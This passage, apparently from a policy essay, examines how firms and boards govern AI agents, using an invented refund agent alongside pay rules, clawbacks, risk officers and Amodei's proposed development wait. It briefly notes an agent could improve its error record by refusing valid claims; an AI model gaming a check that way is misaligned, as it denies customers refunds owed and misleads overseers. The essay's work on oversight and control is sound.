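The result is partly encouraging for disclosure rules about AI agents, because telling shareholders about injuries seems to have protected miners even though shareholders don't bear most of the harm. But federal inspectors wrote the mine-safety citations, using the same definitions at every mine. A law about agents would lack these advantages. Each company would have to find and report its own agents' errors, and a company that checked less would report fewer.

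Disclosure can do harm when the people being measured can influence the measure. New York and Pennsylvania, for example, published death rates for heart-bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons knew more about each patient than the adjustment captured. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that providers responded partly by avoiding very sick patients, whose deaths would worsen their published rates. Patients and hospitals were better matched, but on balance costs rose and sicker patients did worse.

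### A one-page disclosure for the refund agent

A useful disclosure about agents would report facts that others can check. The page below is invented and covers one year at the retailer.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Under $20, paid and not reviewed | 40% of refunds, 12% of the money |
| $20 to $200, paid and logged | 57% of refunds, 68% of the money |
| Over $200, paid after a clerk's approval | 3% of refunds, 20% of the money |
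| Main change this year | On January 1 the limit for payment without approval rose from $50 to $200 |
| Tests before the change | A separate team rechecked 300 refunds of $50 to $200 and found 2 wrong |
| Errors since the change | The team rechecked 300 random decisions and found 6 wrong |
| Worst failure | In November the agent paid 900 refunds twice, costing $36,000, and staff noticed after three days |
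| Staff who can take over | 2 clerks, when checking every refund would take 6 |
| Jobs | 6 clerks in January, 2 in December, no contractors |
| Pay | 40% of the bonus of the manager who sets the limit depends on cost per request, and none on errors |

Most of this would take little work to produce. The payment system already records who approved each refund, and 300 checks at five minutes each take 25 hours. The page also puts together facts that companies usually keep apart, so a reader can see that the retailer quadrupled the limit, lost most of the people who could take the work back, and rewards the responsible manager only for savings. Six mistakes in 300 checks are enough to prompt a question at the annual meeting, but the sample is too small to show that errors have increased, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

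The simplest way for a manager to make the page look better is to tighten the limits in the last week of December and loosen them in January, so the shares should cover the whole year's refunds and not the settings on one day. The manager could also call some payments "goodwill credits" and leave them out. An auditor could catch that by comparing the total with all the money the company returned to customers. Dividing a $600 refund into three payments of $200 would keep it below the limit, so the page should count refunds by order.

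The entry for clerks' approvals is easier to inflate, because approving refunds without reading them raises the share that appears to be under human control. The company could report how many minutes clerks spend on each approval, but a clerk can leave a window open while doing something else. The separate team could test clerks' review better by inserting a few refunds it knows are wrong and publishing the share that clerks stop.

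The error count has a less obvious flaw, similar to the one in the surgeons' figures. If the team looks only for wrong payments, the agent can improve its record by refusing doubtful claims, including valid ones. So the team has to sample refusals as well as payments. It should draw the sample at random from all decisions and report to someone other than the head of customer service.

Publishing some of the information would help fraudsters. Once they know that nobody reviews refunds under $20, they will claim $19. The retailer could publish the shares of approved and unapproved payments and give the exact limits only to its auditor or a regulator. The page would be less informative but would still show a large shift toward unapproved payments.

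Refunds are also too small to warrant disclosure in a large retailer's annual report. A sensible rule would apply to agents that could do serious damage before anyone stopped them. The rule would measure damage as the largest combined loss that the company and outsiders could suffer in the time staff normally take to notice a fault. Counting outsiders' losses would bring in agents that the materiality test misses, such as one that schedules hospital appointments. Companies would have to estimate the loss themselves, and a manager who dislikes disclosure would underestimate it. Regulators could avoid some disputes over these estimates by listing particular uses that require disclosure, as they did with automated vehicles.

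The disclosure could even speed up delegation. Analysts who already rank companies by revenue per employee might also rank them by the share of decisions that agents make without approval, and treat a low share as backward. Managers who worry about their reputations would then copy the leaders, for the reasons Scharfstein and Stein describe, and try to exceed the retailer's 97%. Such a ranking would be harder to defend if the same page also listed the error count, the worst failure and the number of staff who can take over from the agents, but analysts could still publish one.

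## Board duties, pay conditions and limits on delegation

A disclosure page can show investors that a retailer rewards a manager only for savings, but changing the bonus or lowering the refund limit is mainly the board's job. In banking, regulators share that job. In the earlier example, a manager delegates early when $bS > pL$, that is, when the manager's share of the savings exceeds the expected personal loss from a failure. A remedy can therefore raise the loss $L$, lower the share $b$ or lower the chance of failure $p$. The table uses the same invented figures.

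| Term | Remedies | Value at which the manager and the firm agree |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's loss $L$, now $0.5m | Deferral, clawbacks, named responsibility | $1.5m |
| Manager's share $b$, now 1% | Smaller rewards for early savings, pay that depends on safety | 0.33% |
| Chance of failure $p$, now 10% | Independent risk officers, staged authority | Below 6.7% |

Cutting the manager's share by two-thirds has the same effect on this decision as tripling the penalty, and the firm doesn't have to recover money from anyone. But a manager who gains little from savings also has little reason to do the work of installing a good agent. Lowering $p$ reduces the danger of the decision the manager already wants to make, but doesn't discourage the manager from making it.

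### Deferred bonuses

A firm that defers part of a bonus can cancel the unpaid part if something goes wrong. Deferral works mainly by putting pay from other years at risk. In the invented example, deferring only the $100,000 bonus for early savings would raise $L$ to $0.6m, and the manager would still expect to gain $40,000 by delegating early. If the firm instead held back $200,000 of every year's bonus for four years, it would hold up to $800,000 at any time, which would raise $L$ to $1.3m. The manager's expected loss would then be $130,000, more than the $100,000 gain.

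Deferring bonuses also helps with managers who leave, provided the firm can still cancel the unpaid amounts. In banking, new employers often weakened the threat of cancellation by compensating recruits for the bonuses they gave up. Britain's bank regulator responded in 2017 with a rule that allowed the old bank's penalties to apply even after a banker changed jobs.

Britain has some of the longest experience with compulsory deferral. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made large banks defer at least 40% of senior staff's bonuses, and 60% of the largest bonuses. From 2016 the most senior managers had to wait seven years for the last of the money. In October 2025 the regulators cut this to four years, partly to make British banks more competitive.

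Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that British banks posed less risk to the financial system after the first pay rules, but that more of their chief executives left. Banks also faced tougher capital rules in those years, so the pay rules may explain only part of the fall in risk. A laboratory experiment for the Bank of England by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of pay better. People took fewer risks when they could lose their bonus after a bad result, but the effect weakened or vanished when they had to hit a high target to earn any bonus. If a firm defers bonuses but also sets a demanding AI usage target, the deferral may therefore do little to reduce risk-taking.

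In the theoretical model in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), moderate deferral of pay can make bankers more careful, but very strict requirements make them less careful. Bankers put a low value on money they will receive many years later, so rewarding care becomes expensive and shareholders settle for less of it.

Critics also expect firms to make up for deferral by raising salaries, which they can't cancel. When the European Union capped bankers' bonuses in 2014, banks raised fixed pay, and Britain scrapped the cap in 2023 partly for that reason.

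Whether higher salaries undo the remedy depends on which bonuses the firm cuts to pay for them. If the firm in the example halves every bonus, the manager gains only $50,000 from early delegation but still expects to lose $90,000, because the firm holds $400,000 of unpaid bonuses, so the manager waits. If the firm halves the deferred bonuses but leaves the bonus for savings intact, the manager gains $100,000, still expects to lose $90,000, and delegates early. A higher salary also gives the manager more to lose from being dismissed, which further weakens the objection.

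### Clawbacks and what triggers them

Listed American companies must have a policy for clawing back pay from executives, but an AI agent's failure would not normally trigger it. *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden, explains that the trigger is an accounting restatement, in which a company corrects an error in accounts it has already published. The company must then recover any excess incentive pay that its current and former executive officers received in the previous three years, even if none of them did anything wrong.

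Suppose the invented firm's agent fails in 2028 and costs it $150m. The firm records the loss in its 2028 accounts. Its 2027 accounts, which include the early savings, were correct, so it has nothing to restate and nobody has to return a bonus. The rule would apply if the agent kept the books and recorded false sales that the firm later had to correct. Even then, the firm would recover only the excess pay. An executive who received $1m but would have earned $900,000 on the corrected figures would owe $100,000.

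The rule also covers only pay that depends at least partly on financial measures, including the share price. It does not cover a bonus based solely on the number of tasks that agents complete. The head of customer service is probably not an executive officer, so the rule would not cover their pay either.

A rule with such a narrow trigger can lead managers to raise profits in ways it doesn't cover. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that managers at firms that voluntarily adopted clawbacks relied less on accounting choices to inflate reported profits and more on real decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. Cutting back on testing an AI agent would likewise raise profit without requiring a restatement.

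Boards can write broader policies. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested, many of them to meet sales targets. In 2016 and 2017 the bank's board cancelled or took back about $69m of chief executive John Stumpf's pay, without waiting for a restatement. Most of that was unvested shares, which are easier to cancel than cash is to recover. The board acted only after regulators had fined the bank and the scandal was public.

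A company's clawback policy for AI agents could have its own trigger, such as a loss above $5m from an action that no person approved, where the manager had skipped a required test. Without the test condition, a manager who followed every rule but was unlucky would lose as much as one who ignored them. Such a policy may also conflict with employment law. Skadden notes that California generally bars employers from taking back wages they have already paid. The law firm expects the federal clawback rule to override state laws like this, but a company's own broader policy might not have that protection.

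Shareholders are not pressing hard for broader clawback policies. Average support for proposals to strengthen them fell from 17% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, according to KPMG's *On the 2026 compensation committee agenda* (2026), while executive pay plans received about 90% of the vote on average.

### A named person responsible

When several people share a decision, each can say that someone else should have stopped it. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in banking in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms, is meant to prevent this by requiring a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager only if they prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

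A failed computer migration at the British bank TSB resembles early delegation. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system run by a sister company. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In April 2023 regulators fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised the sister company properly and checked that it was ready.

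The failure had cost TSB about £330m in 2018, so the fine was about 0.025% of the bank's loss. In the invented example, a manager who receives 1% of the savings needs to bear 1% of the losses. Fines this small can't impose that share on their own, although a public finding of fault can also end a career. The fine also came five years after the failure, which is beyond many managers' time horizons.

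About 95% of the firms surveyed in the bank regulator's 2020 evaluation said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. Public penalties against senior managers have been rare, which could mean that managers have become careful or that cases are hard to prove.

Few firms outside finance have an equivalent for AI agents. 최 (2026), in *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%*, a Korean news report on a survey that IBM commissioned, writes that 98% of large companies had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But executives disagreed about who should answer for harm by an AI agent, and the most common choice, the chief information or technology officer, got only 17%. The retailer could settle this by naming the head of customer service as responsible for the refund limit. That would be unfair if an engineer or supplier could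 raise the limit without asking, so the named person also needs the power to refuse an increase.

### Pay that depends on safety

Boeing changed its bonus plan after a panel blew out of a 737 Max during a flight in January 2024. Until then, financial results determined 75% of annual bonuses, and operational goals, including safety and quality, determined 25%. From 2024, safety and quality determined 60% of the annual bonus for executives and other non-union staff in the commercial aircraft unit. The change lowers $b$, because a manager who speeds up production now gains less from the extra profit.

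Boeing already had safety and quality goals in its bonus plan when the panel blew out, so giving them a modest weight was evidently not enough. Quality seems to have improved since then, and in October 2025 the American aviation regulator let Boeing raise 737 production from 38 a month to 42. But the regulator had also increased its inspections and Boeing had replaced its chief executive, so nobody can say how much the bonuses contributed.

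Tying pay to safety can fail if the measure is a count of incidents, because the count gives a disaster the same weight as any other incident. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of them employees of its owner, Transocean. In its next proxy statement, Transocean described 2010 as its best year for safety, judged by the rate and potential severity of recorded incidents, and awarded executives bonuses partly on that basis. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

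A bonus for the refund agent's accuracy could fail in the same way, since a year of good monthly error rates might hide one fault that causes thousands of wrong refunds. It is safer to measure precautions. For example, the retailer could pay the savings bonus only if a separate team has finished its tests, enough clerks remain to take over, and staff have practised switching the agent off. A manager can still do these things badly, but can't earn the bonus just because nothing went wrong.

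### Independent risk officers

The best evidence on people whose job is to restrain risk-taking comes from banking. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

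During the 2008 crisis, banks that had higher scores beforehand had fewer bad loans, smaller extreme losses in their share prices and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by lower extreme risk and higher profit relative to assets. The higher profit suggests that strong risk officers did more than make banks avoid risk.

Banks that are already cautious may be more likely to hire strong risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to allow for this, but risk officers were not randomly assigned to banks. The officers also had decades of loan data to work with, while a firm has no such data on its first AI agent.

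A risk officer's independence seems to matter as well as seniority. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the financial crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. At Wells Fargo, the retail bank's risk officer reported to the head of the retail bank, whose sales targets were the problem.

At the retailer, the people who test the refund agent should therefore not work for the head of customer service or share in the savings bonus. They should also be able to block a higher limit, since a tester who can only advise has no more real authority than a clerk with 48 seconds for each refund. A tester who is blamed for failures but gets no credit for savings will tend to refuse too often, so the board should also ask how many good agents the testers have delayed.

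### What the law expects of directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts recognise that directors have a duty to oversee the business. The standard comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. As the state's supreme court later restated it, directors are liable if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore its reports. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so an honest mistake is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

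*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such claims can get past the first stage. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that sold only ice cream. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed a similar claim over the two 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, and Boeing's directors settled for $237.5m. Their insurers paid, so the directors' own $L$ barely changed.

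Claims about AI agents would probably look more like the one involving SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major cyberattack. Shareholders alleged that its board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. The court dismissed the case in 2022 because the company had broken no law and the directors, however poor their oversight, had not acted in bad faith. A retailer's refund agent, for example, could lose a lot of money without breaking any law. An agent that dispenses medicines is closer to the ice cream case, because safety rules govern dispensing and the company can't operate without it.

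In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that the duty also applies to senior officers, who must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them. A head of operations who knows that clerks approve refunds without reading them could have to report the problem. Money from a successful claim normally goes to the company, not to a customer whom the agent harmed.

Most of the benefit of directors' legal duty may come before anyone sues, because directors who know that lawyers may read their minutes have a reason to put AI agents on the agenda. However, they could satisfy the law with a short quarterly report, and courts don't assess whether the report was useful.

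### Whether boards can judge AI agents

Boards have put AI on their agendas quickly. In 2025, 40% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed that a board committee oversaw AI, up from 11% a year earlier, according to figures Skadden cites. The share that mentioned AI in directors' biographies or lists of skills rose from 26% to 44%. These figures cover only America's largest companies, and a director whose biography mentions AI may have taken only a two-day course. Among S&P 500 companies, 20% had at least one director with AI expertise.

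In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of American listed companies, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% rated specialist expertise as very important in choosing the next director, while 81% said the same of fit with the board's culture. Just over a third said one of their main worries was that overreliance on AI would weaken human judgement.

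Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, points out that part-time directors also depend on managers for information. Even a director who has built AI systems would therefore struggle to judge a refund agent from three slides by the manager whose bonus depends on it. A director with no technical training could make good use of an independent test report, because the main questions are how many decisions the testers checked, how many were wrong and who can take over from the agent.

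*AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September 2026 IBM survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40% of those had changed their AI policy or framework in response. The rest may have fixed the problem in other ways, such as by correcting the software.

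More worryingly, 최 reports that 56% of the executives would carry on within set risk limits if adoption outpaced their controls, while 33% would wait. Carrying on is reasonable if the limits suit the agent, but only 37% said their controls were designed to scale with the use of agents. IBM sells AI and advice on controlling it, so it benefits when executives are keen to adopt agents and when they worry about controlling them.

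Investors rarely vote on these matters. Since 2025, the voting adviser Glass Lewis has had a policy on AI under which it may recommend votes against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused shareholders material harm. Without such an incident, it generally makes no recommendation on the subject, so the policy does not address early delegation that has gone well so far. Skadden notes that Glass Lewis will stop offering its standard voting guidelines in 2027 and instead help each client apply its own, so this shared policy may not last.

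### A rule for moving up the ladder

A board could require approval before any AI agent that needs a clerk's sign-off is allowed to act alone, and again before its limits are raised. This standing rule would put checks in place before an accident, whereas companies often add them after one, as Amazon did when it made peer review mandatory for changes to live systems.

A large retailer's directors should not have to review $40 refunds, so the rule on who approves AI agents needs a threshold. Suppose the board's risk committee must approve any agent that could lose more than $1m before staff noticed a fault, and the independent risk officer decides on the rest. The head of customer service wants an agent to pay refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. If staff review the payments once a month, a fault could affect 12,000 refunds, or up to $2.4m, so the request goes to the committee. If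 a separate team checks 20 payments every day, staff would notice on the same day a fault that made every refund wrong. The loss would be limited to 600 payments, or $120,000, so the risk officer can decide on the request within a week.

The threshold gives an impatient manager a reason to add safeguards. The manager will also be tempted to underestimate the possible loss, so the risk officer should calculate it.

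| Step | Evidence from the separate team | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares refunds for a clerk to approve | 300 checks, at most 3 wrong | The team slips in wrong refunds to test the clerks |
| Pays up to $20 alone | 3,000 checks, at most 3 wrong | 20 checks a day |
| Pays up to $200 alone | Three months at the previous step, and a practice shutdown | 20 checks a day, and enough clerks to take over |

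Three mistakes in 3,000 checks would mean that the true error rate was probably below 0.3%. The tests before each step measure such everyday errors well, but the rare fault from the comparison with human clerks, which has a 1% chance of appearing each month, has a 97% chance of staying hidden through a three-month trial. The daily checks take 100 minutes of staff time and limit the rare fault's cost to about $24,000, at $40 a refund, instead of $480,000. Smaller faults take longer to find. One that spoils 5% of refunds would get past 20 checks on about 36% of days, but very rarely for a whole week.

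Directors can come to approve requests as routinely as clerks do. If the committee has an hour for AI at each meeting and receives ten requests, it can give each one six minutes. The threshold helps by limiting the number of requests. Approvals could also expire after a year, so that an agent returns to the previous step unless someone makes the case for it again. The retailer can only do this if it still has enough clerks to approve the refunds, which is why the last step in the table depends on keeping them. The committee should also publish how many requests it has refused or sent back. If it has approved 60 in a row, it should check whether this is because its managers are excellent or because approval has become routine.

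The remaining objection is that these measures slow useful adoption. Delegating in stages can reduce the delay. In the invented example of early delegation, the firm either let its agent act at once or tested it for a year. Suppose it instead lets the agent act alone in a tenth of the business for six months, and everywhere after that. There is still a 10% chance that the agent has a serious fault. The trial reveals four in five such faults, with a tenth of the usual damage, and the firm then spends the second half of the year fixing them.

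| | Expected savings in the first year | Expected loss to the firm | Net for the firm | Net for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate everywhere now | $10m | $15m | −$5m | −$15m |
| Trial in a tenth of the business | $5.1m | $4.2m | +$0.9m | −$1.9m |
| Test for a year | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The trial is the best choice for the firm, which gets about half of the early savings. Society would do slightly better if the firm tested for the full year, because one fault in five escapes the trial and outsiders bear part of the damage. A firm that stages its agents purely in its own interest will therefore tend to move a little too fast for the public. The case for an outside rule depends on how good the firm's trials are, because society would also gain from a trial that caught nine faults in ten.

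### Amodei's proposed wait

AI developers face a similar decision when they choose how soon a new model may help to build the next one. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei (2026) also called for risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies.

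The retailer's agent gains authority when it passes its tests, while Amodei's proposed wait ends on a set date. A date is easy to enforce because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, but it arrives whether or not the company has tested anything. The other parts of the proposal are therefore needed to make the wait useful. Anthropic has some evidence that a delay can be useful. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

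OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to the retailer's rule on the same day. They want developers to prove their safeguards before AI crosses each new threshold of ability, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Tests suit refunds well because clerks can count the wrong ones, but nobody has an equally good way to measure the dangers of a model that designs its successor. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects disputed judgements about such risks to be unavoidable for now, which is an argument for a limit that doesn't depend on those judgements.

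Many critics think the waiting period is too short. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how much it would delay several milestones, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

| Wait | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
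| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they support each other less than they appear to, and Lifland describes the estimates as highly uncertain. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not add that much time. Lifland supports the wait as a first step but wants a longer one, along with a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international agreement.

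David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, objects that the plan would do too much. He called it "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. This objection is stronger against audits and embedded evaluators than against the wait, which would barely affect a small company unless it is building a frontier model. A threshold based on possible damage, like the retailer's, would also exempt most small models, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

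Anthropic has adopted a wait of its own, but of only 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies from investors who want new models. Anthropic announced the wait in November, after listing its shares earlier that month. Competition could explain the gap even if investors weren't short-sighted, because a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't. Amodei argues that only a law can make every developer comply, and describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow longer.

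The retailer could require the agent both to spend a minimum time at each step, for example three months, and to pass its tests before moving to the next. Customers often take weeks to dispute a refund, so some errors will not show up in the first few days, however many payments the team checks. Under this rule, the manager couldn't get the agent to the next step by December by testing faster or by waiting without testing.
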